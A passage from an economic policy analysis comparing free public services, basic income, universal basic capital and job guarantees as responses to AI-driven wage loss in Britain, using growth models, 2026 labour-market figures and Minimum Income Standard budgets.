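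Growiec and colleagues say this advantage depends on preventing people from selling their stakes or accumulating other people's, since ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. A citizen in debt could spend the dividends but couldn't sell the shares, so UBC offers less of the freedom that Standing values in cash. Trammell and Ho's three reasons for overriding the presumption for cash could justify this restriction: people might invest badly, a few large owners might gain too much political influence, and a large fund might invest more cheaply than millions of small savers.

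Growiec and colleagues describe one version of the idea, in which large firms would have to transfer part of their market value to a public fund, and the fund would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. A Berggruen Institute paper on universal basic capital mentions a related suggestion by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called "universal basic compute". Each person would receive part of a powerful AI system's capacity, a benefit in kind that they could use, donate or sell for cash.

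Growiec and colleagues don't assess UBS, but in their model, free services worth the same to everybody would act like an equal payment, so funding them from capital taxes should narrow inequality in much the same way. If capital income doubled as the economy grew, however, a citizen's stake in capital would pay twice as much, while a free bus service would still provide the same rides. Gough's aim of providing enough for everybody could therefore succeed while most people fell far behind the owners of capital. The Autonomy Institute's call for public luxury partly avoids this problem because its standard rises with expectations, but the budget would have to rise too.

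Services have the advantage while AI is less capable, because they need no large stock of assets. If shares pay 4% a year, the insurance clerk and her partner would need £78,000 of them to replace the £60 a week they lost in the earlier pay-cut example, and £780,000 to replace the whole £600 wage. Such stakes are plausible only if AI makes the economy much richer, or after decades of saving. Growiec and colleagues' model is about the long run and makes no quantitative predictions, so it offers little guidance on how a household would manage until then.

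### Keeping people in work

A government could instead aim for full employment, for example through a job guarantee, under which the state offers a job at a fixed wage to anyone who wants one. Supporters think a society should try to keep people in jobs before planning how to support people who have none.

Part of the case for keeping people in work is that a job gives them a routine, colleagues and a sense of being useful as well as money. Policymakers could easily overlook this, because research on AI and jobs concentrates on output and employment and, according to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), rarely considers the effect on well-being. Well-being rose only briefly in the OpenResearch cash trial, which suggests that money by itself may not keep people content for long. The trial is weak evidence for the benefits of work, however, since most recipients had jobs.

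A guaranteed job would also replace much more of a lost wage than free services could. At £12 an hour for 35 hours, the insurance clerk would earn £420 a week before tax, compared with savings of at most £60 on buses, phones and broadband. The guarantee would also address the worry that free services let employers cut wages, because workers could leave for the public job if a private employer offered much less.

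But the state has to find something useful for people to do. Advocates of services have a good reply, since a government could hire people to provide the services it was making free. More childcare, social care and bus routes would all need staff. If Anna Coote is right that much of this work depends on human relationships, it may also be hard for AI to take over.

A job guarantee and universal basic services don't fit together perfectly. Childcare needs trained and willing staff, and a nursery that had to employ anyone who was out of work would probably be worse. Training takes time, and former office workers may not want to become carers. A job guarantee also offers nothing to people who are too ill to work or who already look after relatives full-time, so they would still need services, cash or both.

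If transformative AI arrived, a machine could do every guaranteed job better and probably more cheaply, so the wage would in effect be a basic income with a requirement to turn up. Some people might still prefer the job to being idle, but others would resent it, and an unconditional payment would suit them better.

### Why a payment to everyone might not slow layoffs

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which competing firms automate more than is good even for themselves. Workers are also customers, so each layoff reduces spending. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all of the savings on wages, but its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

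In a hypothetical industry of seven firms, a day's work costs £100 when a person does it and £30 when AI does, so automating a job saves £70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, and so loses £70 of income. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so its sales fall by £35, or £5 per firm. The firm that automates therefore gains £65, while the industry as a whole gains only £35.

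Firms don't automate everything at once, because some tasks are harder to hand over. Suppose that each further percentage point of tasks adds £1 a day to the cost of switching a task. In general,

share of tasks each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) / k

share that would maximise the firms' combined profit = (s − ℓ) / k

where s is the saving per task (£70), ℓ is the industry's lost sales per task (£35), N is the number of firms (7) and k measures how quickly the difficulty rises (£100). Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would make more profit if they stopped at 35%. Both workers and owners lose from the difference. No firm has a reason to hold back alone, since it would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs and would save nothing itself.

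A basic income doesn't change this calculation. It goes to everyone, employed or not, so it raises the industry's sales by the same amount whatever any one firm decides. A firm considering one more layoff still expects to save £70 and lose £5. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that higher profits might attract new firms, which would make the problem slightly worse because each firm would bear an even smaller share of the lost sales. They caution that their result applies to a payment funded from general revenue, not to every kind of UBI.

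Other policies do affect the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them together. Applying the formulas in *The AI Layoff Trap* to the seven firms gives these results:

| Policy | Share each firm automates | Share that maximises combined profit | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, or a basic income | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Benefits for displaced workers that raise the replaced share of pay from 30% to 65% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15 points |
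| Workers receive half of all profits | 63.6% | 35% | 28.6 points |
| A tax of £30 on each automated task | 35% | 35% | None |

In the second row, better benefits for displaced workers halve the gap, even though firms automate slightly more than before. The benefits keep up customers' spending, so layoffs do less damage to sales and each firm has even less reason to avoid laying people off. Only the tax brings automation down to the level that is best for the firms as a group.

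Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't discuss free services, so what follows is an inference from their model. Free buses and broadband would go to everyone, like a basic income, and would save households about the same whether they had work or not, so they should leave each firm's incentive to automate unchanged. The UCL homes and meals would go only to poor households. A worker who became eligible after losing a job would have more of her income replaced, as in the second row of the table, so these services would limit the damage but wouldn't discourage layoffs.

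Two side effects of free services could matter more. If the state hired displaced workers to run the services, their new wages would replace more of the lost pay and narrow the gap. If people accepted lower pay because their living costs had fallen, firms would save less by using AI. In the example, cutting the wage from £100 to £80 a day reduces the share of automated tasks from 65% to 46%. That keeps more people employed, but each remaining worker earns £20 a day less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the extreme case, in which wages fall almost to the cost of AI, as a Pyrrhic solution.

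The model helps show which policies change a firm's decision, but it is much less useful for estimating how many jobs are at stake. Its basic version assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. It also measures everything in money, so it understates how much people gain when AI makes goods cheaper. The 65% and 35% figures are based on illustrative inputs, and the paper has no data showing that real firms are automating twice as much as they should.

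### What £42 billion a year would buy

The table gives rough estimates of how the insurance couple would fare under each option after losing the whole £600 wage. Each option has the same budget, equal to the annual cost of the UCL services. The share calculation assumes a 4% return, and the jobs calculation adds 25% to wages for supervision and materials. The estimates exclude the tax needed to pay for the options.

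| Use of the money | What it provides | Weekly help for the couple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UCL services | Buses and information for all, homes and meals for some | Up to £60 in saved bills, and more with a free home |
| Equal cash payment | £12.47 a week per person | £24.94 |
| Cash for 3 million jobless people | £270 a week each | £270 |
| Shares for everyone | About £650 of shares per person each year | £1 after one year, or about £25 after reinvesting for 18 years |
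| Guaranteed jobs | 1.5 million jobs at £420 a week | £420 before tax |

The jobs and the targeted cash help this couple most because they exclude everyone still in work. They would do nothing for a colleague who kept her job at lower pay. Both also become less adequate as more people need them. If 10 million people were out of work, the targeted payment would fall from £270 to £81 a week, and there would be about one guaranteed job for every seven people out of work.

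Funding is therefore a large part of the disagreement. Services, cash and public jobs can all rely on taxes on pay, which would raise less money as wages fell, or on taxes on capital, which might not. UBC could avoid relying on either tax in the long run, but a government would first have to acquire the shares.

People also disagree about whether free services are worth their cost. Services are better than cash where the state can supply something more cheaply than households can buy it, or where cash would only drive up the price. They are worse where recipients would rather have spent the money on something else. The answer can differ from one service to another, such as buses and meals, so a single choice between services and cash is too coarse.

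The case for cash also depends on how much of a household's budget services can cover. If they covered half of what a family needs, a basic income could be half as large. If they covered a tenth, a family without work would depend almost entirely on its cash income, and Standing's point about insecurity would be very hard to answer.

Much of the disagreement over policy is about how far wages will fall. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (Cheng and Schaal, 2026) describes a debate between people who expect AI to reallocate labour gradually, as earlier technologies did, and people who expect it to displace much of the working class within a decade. The first group talks about retraining and the second about basic income. Gradual reallocation would strengthen the case for free services, while rapid displacement would strengthen the case for cash, guaranteed jobs and claims on capital.

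A government has to act before it knows which forecast is right. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026), who studied how AI might affect the American economy and federal debt, conclude that policies that can cope with different scenarios would be especially valuable. Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas of Google DeepMind also used durability across scenarios as one of their tests when they compared eleven policies in a July 2026 essay, *Economic Policy for AGI*. By that standard, free services are a reasonable part of a plan but a poor choice for the whole plan. They would still be useful after a collapse in wages, but they couldn't replace the lost income.

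## How far wages might fall, and for whom

Economists' models of AI's effect on wages give results ranging from steady growth to a fall of nearly two thirds. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about whether production will still need people for anything essential, and how quickly that changes.

### When AI raises pay and when it lowers it

If AI looks up policies and drafts letters in the insurance office but a clerk still has to decide each claim, she gets through more claims a day, so her work is worth more to the insurer. If AI decides routine claims alone and only disputed ones need a person, the number of people who can settle disputes limits how many policies the insurer can sell, so it will pay them well. If AI can settle the disputes too, the insurer has no reason to pay a clerk more than the software would cost.

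Growiec and colleagues cover all three cases with a single production function, a formula for how much an economy can make from its resources:

Y = [αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ]^(1/θ)

S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω]^(1/ω)

Y is output, K is physical capital (including computers and robots) and S is all the thinking that directs it. H is the thinking supplied by people, and AI is the thinking supplied by software. The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1. The exponents θ and ω describe how easily one input can replace another. Growiec and colleagues set θ below zero because machines and thinking can't fully replace each other.

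The important exponent for wages is ω. Thinking requires both people and AI when ω is below zero, but AI can do it alone when ω is above zero. For example, consider a case where β is one half, people supply 1 unit of thinking, and AI grows from 1 unit to 100. If ω is −1, total thinking rises only from 1 to 1.98 because the supply of human thinking limits it, and people's share of what the economy pays for thinking rises from 50% to 99%. If ω is 1, total thinking rises to 50.5 and people's share falls to 1%.

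In the middle case, ω is below zero for some essential tasks and above zero for others. As AI makes the automated tasks cheap, workers move to the tasks that aren't automated, where labor remains scarce.

| Case | Share of income going to physical capital | Labour share | Share going to AI software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is a tool for people | Settles at a stable level | Settles at a stable level | Rises at first, then falls towards zero |
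| AI does some essential tasks alone | Settles at a stable level | Settles at a stable level | May stay high for longer, then falls towards zero |
| AI does all essential tasks | Approaches 100% | Falls towards zero | May soar at first, then falls towards zero |

Individual workers can suffer large losses even if the labour share stays stable, as in the middle case. The clerk may not be able to learn to settle disputes, and the insurer may need only a few people who can. Growiec and colleagues expect pay to rise for people whose jobs include essential tasks that are hard to automate. People whose jobs AI can do entirely would earn only what the AI costs to run.

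Some work may stay human for a long time. In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) separated temporary barriers to automation, such as regulation and unwritten know-how, from more lasting ones. The lasting ones apply to work such as religious practice, sport, the arts and the oversight of AI. It is unclear how many people such work could employ.

### How far average pay could fall

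The three cases describe shares of income, but pay also depends on how fast the economy grows. Korinek and Suh (2024) simulated both income shares and growth in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. Automation pushes wages down by displacing workers, but it also makes investment more profitable, and the extra capital pushes wages up by making workers scarce again.

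| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail that stays human | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

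The 5- and 20-year dates come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who gave that range in May 2023 for when AI might match people. Korinek and Suh's settings imply that the wage falls by 64% in the collapse, from about 1.40 in the model's units to 0.50. Output in the two AGI scenarios eventually grows by 18% a year, so people would be losing pay while the economy got richer very quickly.

Smaller falls can happen well before that. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formula to a sudden advance in AI, before investors have time to respond. The last row shows what happens if investors later double the capital stock.

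| Share of tasks machines can do | Change in output | Change in wages | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 61% (the starting point) | None | None | 66% |
| 67.5% | +14% | −10% | 52% |
| 74% | +25% | −31% | 36% |
| 82% or more | +31% | −64% | 18% |
| 74%, with twice as much capital | +84% | +49% | 53% |

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages are lowest when machines can do 82% of tasks and people are still essential for the other 18%. There are then too many workers for those remaining tasks, so some have to compete with machines, and that competition sets everybody's wage. But with enough investment, the same advance in automation that cut wages by 31% raises them by 49%. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as its extent. Korinek and Suh chose the model's settings to illustrate the theory, so these percentages aren't forecasts.

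According to Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), output in rich countries has grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution, and wages grew with it because labour was the scarce input. If machines can do whatever people do, adding a machine is as good as adding a worker, so labour stops being scarce and wages could collapse.

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is more hopeful about pay. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he argues that after AGI a worker would earn the value of the computing power it would take to replace her. That amount would stop growing while the economy kept expanding, so he also expects labour's share of national income to fall to zero. Yet he calculates that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI.

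In his proof, some workers move to a zone without AI, where they work as they used to and produce as much as they did before AGI. If that were more than they add to the AI economy, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already maximizes output, so they must add, and earn, at least that much in the AI economy.

The proof works only if skill and computing power are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that if a zone also needed land or energy, it would have to compete for them with the AI economy, though he expects AI to expand the supply of both. Judging by Korinek and Suh's figures, this competition could be severe. Before AGI, the workers in their model produce 2.14 units of output using 4.6 units of capital, and 0.73 units of that output go to the capital's owners. After AGI, the same capital could earn 2.30 units elsewhere, so the workers couldn't afford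 to rent it even with their entire output. Most people today work with buildings and equipment that somebody else owns, so it would be risky to treat current wages as a floor.

Restrepo's result also concerns total pay, which can rise even if some workers lose. If computing power is the main limit on automation, he expects gradual change, with workers moving to other tasks as AI takes over some of theirs. If the main limit is knowing how to automate a task, firms can adopt each new method as soon as it works, and the workers affected may lose much of their income at once.

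### The case for modest effects

Official American projections do not include collapses like these. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth in most private businesses over the next decade. By the end of the decade, those businesses would be about 1% more productive than they would be without AI.

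Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, start from those projections and add four scenarios with larger effects. They don't assign them probabilities because they think doing so would be extremely difficult. In the first scenario, all incomes rise in proportion. In the second, only the richest fifth gain. The third adds job losses, leaving 2% fewer people in work. In the fourth, 6% fewer people work and all the gains go to capital owners in the richest fifth. None assumes an outright pay cut for people who keep their jobs.

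Dynan and colleagues also give reasons the effects could be smaller than in any of their scenarios. American output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even as several major technologies arrived. Public resistance could slow adoption. In a 2025 survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. AI might also narrow pay gaps if it helps less educated workers most.

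The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because earlier technologies left a great deal of essential work that only people could do, and optimists and pessimists disagree about whether AI will do the same. Growiec and colleagues accept that AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing outside a few uses, such as coding and telemarketing, but they attribute this to slow adoption and the time firms need to reorganise. They also cite an estimate that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete doubles every seven months. If that continues, the small effects so far are a poor guide to the 2030s, though they are still useful for judging the next year or two.

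Predicted timelines for AGI have also shortened. Korinek (2024) reports that in the 2010s the median AI researcher expected AGI in the second half of this century. By early 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI was predicting it in about five years. These predictions aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from a survey and the second from a single executive with a commercial interest. Both also concern what AI will be able to do, so using them to forecast wages requires further assumptions about adoption and investment.

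### The labour market in late 2026

By November 2026 the American and British labour markets were both weak in places, but neither had collapsed. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that US unemployment fell to 4.0% that month. The number of jobs also fell, by 6,000, when analysts had expected it to grow by about 90,000. Hourly pay rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7% less than a year earlier.

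The low unemployment rate is only partly reassuring, because the labour force shrank by a million over the year and people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Some economists took the figures as a sign of full employment, with few people left to hire, while others were more worried.

British unemployment was 4.6% between July and September, and annual growth in regular pay slowed to 3.5%, according to EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026). Vacancies fell to 690,000, which ActionForex's *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6%* (2026) describes as the lowest level since 2014 outside the pandemic. A household survey showed 155,000 more people in work, but payroll employment fell by 34,000. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) warned that the survey's short-term estimates are uncertain.

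Young people in Britain were doing much worse than older workers. Youth unemployment reached 16.4% in the quarter to July before dropping below 16%, according to Pertemps' *Unemployment Levels Creep Up Again While Private Sector Wage Growth Falls*. Vigar's *Labour Market Briefing* (2026) reports that around a million young people were neither working nor studying, the most since 2013. Hospitality and retail, where many people get their first job, lost 140,000 jobs in a year.

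These figures don't support blaming AI for all this. Small British firms told the ONS that labour costs and the state of the economy were holding back recruitment. Waiting tables and stacking shelves are physical jobs, so current AI is unlikely to be the main reason they are disappearing. In America, the clearest effect of AI in Rainey's account is that heavy investment in it helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

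Employers' explanations are weak evidence of whether AI is reducing employment. A firm may blame labour costs when it has found software that does the work of a new recruit, or blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. A better test would compare young people in jobs that AI can do with people of the same age in jobs that it can't, ideally at the same firms. If employment fell only in the first group, AI would be a much more likely cause. National totals combine the two groups, so they could hide a sharp fall in hiring for junior office jobs.

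Growiec and colleagues cite a finding by Minniti and colleagues that AI development has systematically lowered the labour share across European regions. This supports the idea that AI shifts income from workers to owners, but it doesn't show that pay has fallen.

### Who loses first

Cheng and Schaal expect the first losses to fall on people at the start of their careers and on well-paid office workers, such as software engineers, financial analysts and legal associates. They base this on what AI can do, not on measured job losses. They also cite a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI will reshape about half of American jobs, but reshaping a job is different from eliminating it, and some of those workers may end up better paid.

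Korinek's Bank of England lecture gives a similar order, in which mental work loses value first and physical work follows once robots can build more robots. Growiec and colleagues agree that physical work may take longer to automate, and they think a shortage of robots could temporarily benefit manual workers. A plumber might therefore gain from AI for some years while an insurance clerk loses.

The timing of job losses may depend on the business cycle. Cheng and Schaal cite research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. If so, firms could spend several years learning to use AI without many layoffs, then cut a large number of jobs when sales fall. Low unemployment in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence against large job losses later.

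Losses in offices could also spread to lower-paid work. Many former clerks will apply for jobs in shops, warehouses and care homes. With more applicants, those employers could offer lower wages, even if AI could do none of the work. In one extension of Korinek and Suh's model, in which workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of the most skilled earns more and more while AI makes the majority's work less valuable.

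The UCL scheme concentrates its homes and meals on the poorest households. Some have no earner, so a fall in wages would not directly reduce their income. Others rely on jobs such as cleaning, where AI cannot replace workers without a capable robot. These households may well need the help more than office workers do, but they are less likely to be the first to lose pay because of AI.

If a couple each take home £422 a week and one of them loses an office job, they lose half their income. The remaining £422 is still well above the £250 or so of an average household in the poorest tenth, so they would probably qualify for neither a home nor meals. A single clerk who lost the same job would fall much further down the income scale and might qualify for both. But the UCL homes take seven years to build, and in Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario wages collapse after three years.

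### Three test cases

Three simplified cases cover most of the ways AI might reduce earnings without removing the need for human work. The table shows their effect on a worker who takes home £422 a week, assumed to be in the lower-paid half of earners, and on the insurance clerk on £600, assumed to be in the upper half.

| Test case | Weekly loss on £422 | Weekly loss on £600 |
| --- | --- | --- |
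| Pay falls by 10% for everyone | £42 | £60 |
| Pay falls by 30% for the lower-paid half of workers | £127 | Nothing |
| One worker in ten loses all earnings | £422 or nothing | £600 or nothing |

For simplicity, take-home pay in each case falls by the same percentage as pay before tax. In practice, the personal allowance would make the fall slightly smaller. Prices and benefits stay as they are, and the cases leave out any unemployment benefit the household could claim.

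The 10% wage cut is the mildest case for any one household, and the one free services are most likely to cushion. It is still far larger than the 0.7% loss of purchasing power in the United States in the year to November 2026. In Korinek and Suh's model, a 10% cut would require the share of tasks machines can do to rise suddenly from 61% to 67.5%.

In the second case, losses spread from offices into lower-paid jobs, while people with scarce skills keep their pay. This case also fairly tests the UCL claim about a 30% fall in basic pay, because it applies the cut to the workers the claim seems to be about.

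In the third case, one in ten people now in work loses their job and does not find another. If they all kept looking, British unemployment would rise from 4.6% to about 14%. That rate is higher than 10%, the middle of the three levels for which Anthropic has proposed policies. The share of workers losing their jobs is also larger than the 6% loss in Dynan and colleagues' most severe scenario. The first to lose their jobs would probably include many junior office staff, with little saved and no recent experience of other work.

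All three cases remove a similar amount of pay from the economy. The first removes 10% of total pay. The second removes 9% if the lower-paid half of workers receive 30% of all pay, and the third removes 10% if the people who lose their jobs earned average wages. An average fall of about 10% could therefore mean that a worker on £422 a week loses £42 of it, or all of it.

A 64% fall in everyone's wages would leave the clerk with £216 a week. Most working households would then face something close to the third case, so a separate case is unnecessary, but far fewer people would still earn enough to help them.

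## How much of a minimum budget services cover, and what still needs cash

The three test cases show how much pay a worker might lose, but how well free services would make up for the loss depends on what she has to buy. The Minimum Income Standard (MIS) is a good British measure of that. It is a budget that panels of the public draw up for a socially acceptable minimum standard of living. Portes and colleagues thought a list of necessities like this was easier to explain than a poverty line based on relative income and fitted UBS better, so the MIS is a fair test of their scheme.

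### How the panels set the budget

The latest figures come from the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026). Researchers at Loughborough University recruit small groups, each from one type of household, such as parents or pensioners, to discuss what that type of household needs. Members are asked to think about an invented person instead of themselves. They imagine walking around that person's home and agree what should be in it, how good it should be and how long it should last, then do the same for life outside the home. Later groups check the list and settle disagreements. A nutritionist checks the diet, an energy specialist works out the heating, and the researchers price everything in ordinary shops. Most of the food is a supermarket's own brand, but not its cheapest range.

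Groups last wrote the list from scratch in 2024. For the 2026 budgets, 13 new groups of seven to nine people reviewed it and could change an item only if they agreed on a clear reason. Working-age adults without children, for example, added £5.99 a month for a streaming service. Some members could have managed without one, but others argued that people talk about these programmes and anyone who can't watch them feels left out. The standard goes well beyond survival because it is meant to give people "the opportunities and choices necessary to participate in society".

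The budgets are for people in reasonably good health who live in towns and cities outside London, and are based on low East Midlands rents. Disabled people and Londoners need more. Even so, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Households living below a Minimum Income Standard*, 52.6% of British children already live below the standard. A single adult who works full time on the National Living Wage, the legal minimum for people aged 21 and over, has 73% of what she needs.

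### What the free services would pay for

The table gives the weekly budget for a single working-age adult and for a couple with two children, one aged two to four and one at primary school. The last column shows what the four new UCL services would cover.

| Weekly budget, 2026 | Single adult | Couple with two children | Would the UCL services cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rent | £136.93 | £184.11 | Yes, for households with a free home |
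| Council tax | £23.56 | £36.66 | Yes, for households with a free home |
| Fuel and water | £37.60 | £67.24 | Yes, for households with a free home |
| Phones, broadband and other household services | £5.21 | £11.84 | Yes |
| Food, including takeaways and meals out | £79.71 | £211.49 | A third, for households that get free meals |
| Travel other than by car | £47.86 | £41.28 | Local buses only |
| Social and cultural life | £63.67 | £179.68 | The television licence only |
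| Personal care and health costs | £45.52 | £117.56 | No |
| Household goods | £16.25 | £31.69 | No |
| Clothing | £14.83 | £50.43 | No |
| Alcohol | £8.37 | £13.43 | No |
| Insurance and home upkeep | £3.83 | £10.44 | No |
| Car | None | £88.86 | No |
| Childcare | None | £264.93 | Not in the 2017 scheme |
| Total | £483.32 | £1,309.64 | |

Converting this into a sum of money requires a few assumptions, most of which favour the services. The calculation below assumes that the government would raise the UCL utilities allowance, which was £1,250 a year (£24 a week), to cover each household's fuel and water bills in full. Without that increase, the single adult would have to pay another £14 a week and the family another £43. The calculation also values the licence at £3 a week and free meals at a third of the food budget, although that budget includes snacks and takeaways.

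Free buses count as a benefit worth £21.20 a week, the UCL value for a regular passenger. The family gets this only once, because one parent has the car. A lone parent with the same two children needs £6.83 for travel other than by car, so most of the couple's £41.28 for such travel is probably for the second adult.

| Cash still needed each week | Single adult | Couple with two children, both working | Same couple, with no childcare to pay for |
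| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new free services | £483 | £1,310 | £1,045 |
| Free buses and information | £454 | £1,274 | £1,009 |
| A free home as well | £256 | £986 | £721 |
| A third of meals as well | £229 | £915 | £650 |

How much of a minimum budget the services cover depends almost entirely on whether they include a home. With a free home, they cover 47% of a single adult's budget, or 53% if she also gets free meals. Without either, they cover 6% of her budget and about 3% of the family's. Standing's objection that free services leave people without a secure income is therefore very strong for the large majority who would get only free bus travel and information services. For a single person with a free home, a basic income could be about half as large as it would otherwise need to be.

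The information service would save a person living alone about £8 a week at the prices in the 2026 budget. Reed's figures, based on 2017 prices, implied a saving of £11.30, so the saving has fallen despite nine years of inflation.

Free childcare would save the working family £265 a week, almost as much as a free home. With both, they would need £721 in cash. But a parent who loses a job can look after the children, so free childcare would then save the family less, as would a free bus to work. The childcare might still help that parent look for another job.

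Households still need cash for a service that is free in principle if it charges for some things or has long queues, as the health costs in the table show. Adults in the MIS budgets pay for dental check-ups, glasses and, in England, prescriptions. Since 2024 the panels have also budgeted £200 a year for each working-age adult for things like physiotherapy or counselling, because people wait so long for these on the NHS.

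### Full pay, lower pay and no pay

The next table compares the cash each household needs with the cash it has. The single adult is the worker from the test cases who takes home £422 a week. The parents take home £600 each, like the insurance clerk. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation calculates that a couple with two children must each earn £38,700 a year before tax to reach the standard. That is roughly £600 a week each after tax, so this family starts with just enough.

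| Household | No new free services | Free buses and information | A free home as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single adult on £422 | £61 short | £32 short | £166 to spare |
| Single adult, pay down 30% | £188 short | £159 short | £40 to spare |
| Single adult, no earnings, on benefits | £245 short | £216 short | £162 short |
| Couple with children on £600 each | Just enough | £36 to spare | £324 to spare |
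| Same couple, both with pay down 30% | £360 short | £324 short | £36 short |
| Same couple, no earnings, on benefits | £593 short | £557 short | £432 short |

The UCL claim about a 30% pay cut holds for the single worker if she has a free home. She could lose £127 a week and still have £40 more than she needs. But the costing showed that a single person on her wage has little chance of getting one of the homes. With only free buses and information, she would be £159 short, and the extra income tax that pays for the scheme would take back almost all of the £29 she saves.

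The rows for lower pay leave out Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, though a private tenant on £295 a week would probably get some. The rows for no earnings include it. After rent and council tax, out-of-work benefits leave a single adult with about £77 of the £323 a week she needs for everything else, or 24%. The couple have about £231 of the £824 they need, or 28%. The gap has been growing. In Loughborough University's *A Minimum Income Standard for the UK in 2024* (2024), a single adult on out-of-work benefits had 28% of the standard and was £218 a week short.

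A free home is worth less to people on benefits, because Universal Credit already pays most of their rent. The Foundation assumes that Universal Credit covers 88% of a low private rent, which leaves the single adult £16 a week to pay. A free home would save her that £16, her fuel and water bills and any council tax she still pays. It would therefore leave her only about £54 a week better off, compared with £198 for someone in work who gets no help with rent. The figure for the couple is based on the assumption that they would keep at least as much of their benefits as a similar family in social housing, who have 35% of the standard.

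The single adult on benefits falls short even on a tighter budget than MIS. In an emergency, people put off buying clothes and furniture and stop going out, so MIS may be too generous a test. But if she spends nothing on clothing, household goods, alcohol or any kind of social life, she is still £116 a week short with free buses and information, and £62 short with a free home. She couldn't live like that for long, and she would be short of money for food and heating from the start.

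### Needs that are hard to meet in kind

The budget items that free services don't cover mostly vary from person to person. When the panels discussed hair, for example, some members thought braiding was a luxury, but others explained that it was ordinary care for their children. The panels settled on enough money for a monthly visit to a hairdresser, which covers a range of styles. A public hairdressing service would have to decide such questions case by case. Health costs vary even more, and the MIS budgets exclude the extra costs of disability.

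Other needs, such as birthday presents, are hard to supply as services because part of their value comes from a person choosing them. For much of social life, the panels set aside a sum, such as enough for three paid activities a week, and let people decide how to spend it. If the panels, which write the most detailed list of necessities in Britain, allocate money for these things instead of listing them, a public service is unlikely to be better at choosing them.

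A government could solve some of this problem with vouchers, for clothes or leisure centres for example. But the more things a voucher can buy, the more it resembles cash, and a voucher for only a few things brings the problem back.

People also need cash to meet existing financial commitments, most of which MIS leaves out. Its budgets are for households that rent, and they don't include mortgages, car loans, credit card debt or maintenance payments to a former partner. Someone who has lost her job can stop buying clothes at once, but she risks losing her home if she stops paying her mortgage.

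These commitments matter most to people on middle and higher pay, who may also be the first to lose their jobs to AI. Suppose the insurance clerk lives alone and has a £200,000 mortgage over 25 years at 4.5%. She pays about £257 a week, £120 more than the rent in the MIS budget. Free buses and information would save her the equivalent of about a ninth of that payment. A rent-free home would help only if she gave up the one she was buying, and if many office workers had to sell at once, the sale might not clear her loan.

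She also has less room to cut back than her former salary suggests, because the mortgage took 43% of her take-home pay before she lost her job. The poorest tenants, whom the UCL scheme was designed for, have few such commitments and would gain much more from a free home. Free services therefore tend to suit people who were already poor better than people who have suddenly become poor.

### Why the £20 supplement adds so little

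The basic income supplement that Portes and colleagues modelled would give £20 a week to every person, including children. Paying that to 65 million people would cost about £68 billion a year. The supplement would be taxable, replace Child Benefit, and reduce unemployment benefit, disability benefits and the state pension by the same amount. These adjustments would reduce the net cost to £44.5 billion, slightly more than the four services together. To pay for it, the government would abolish the last £4,300 of the personal allowance.

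After all this, households in the poorest three deciles gain only £3 to £5 a week, and the average household in deciles 5 to 10 loses £1.64.

The gain is small because the scheme mostly replaces a tax allowance with a supplement of about the same value. An allowance of £4,300 saves a basic-rate taxpayer £860 a year, or £16.54 a week. The supplement is worth £16 a week to her after tax, so she ends up 54p a week worse off. Two very large sums of public money cancel out. Reed and Percy noted this, and said that the allowance already works somewhat like a universal payment.

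People on benefits don't gain either. A jobless person receives £20 and loses £20 of unemployment benefit. Parents receive £20 for each child but lose Child Benefit, which was already worth about that much for a first child. The people who gain had neither a tax allowance to lose nor a benefit to reduce. A man with no income who lives on his wife's earnings would be £16 better off. The richest decile gains about £5 a week, because many people in it already earned too much to get the allowance.

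It is also unclear whether the sums balance. The first £7,200 cut from the allowance was supposed to raise £45 billion, so at the same rate the last £4,300 would raise about £27 billion. More people would pay tax as the allowance fell, which would add to that, but the 2017 report doesn't explain how the total reaches £44.5 billion.

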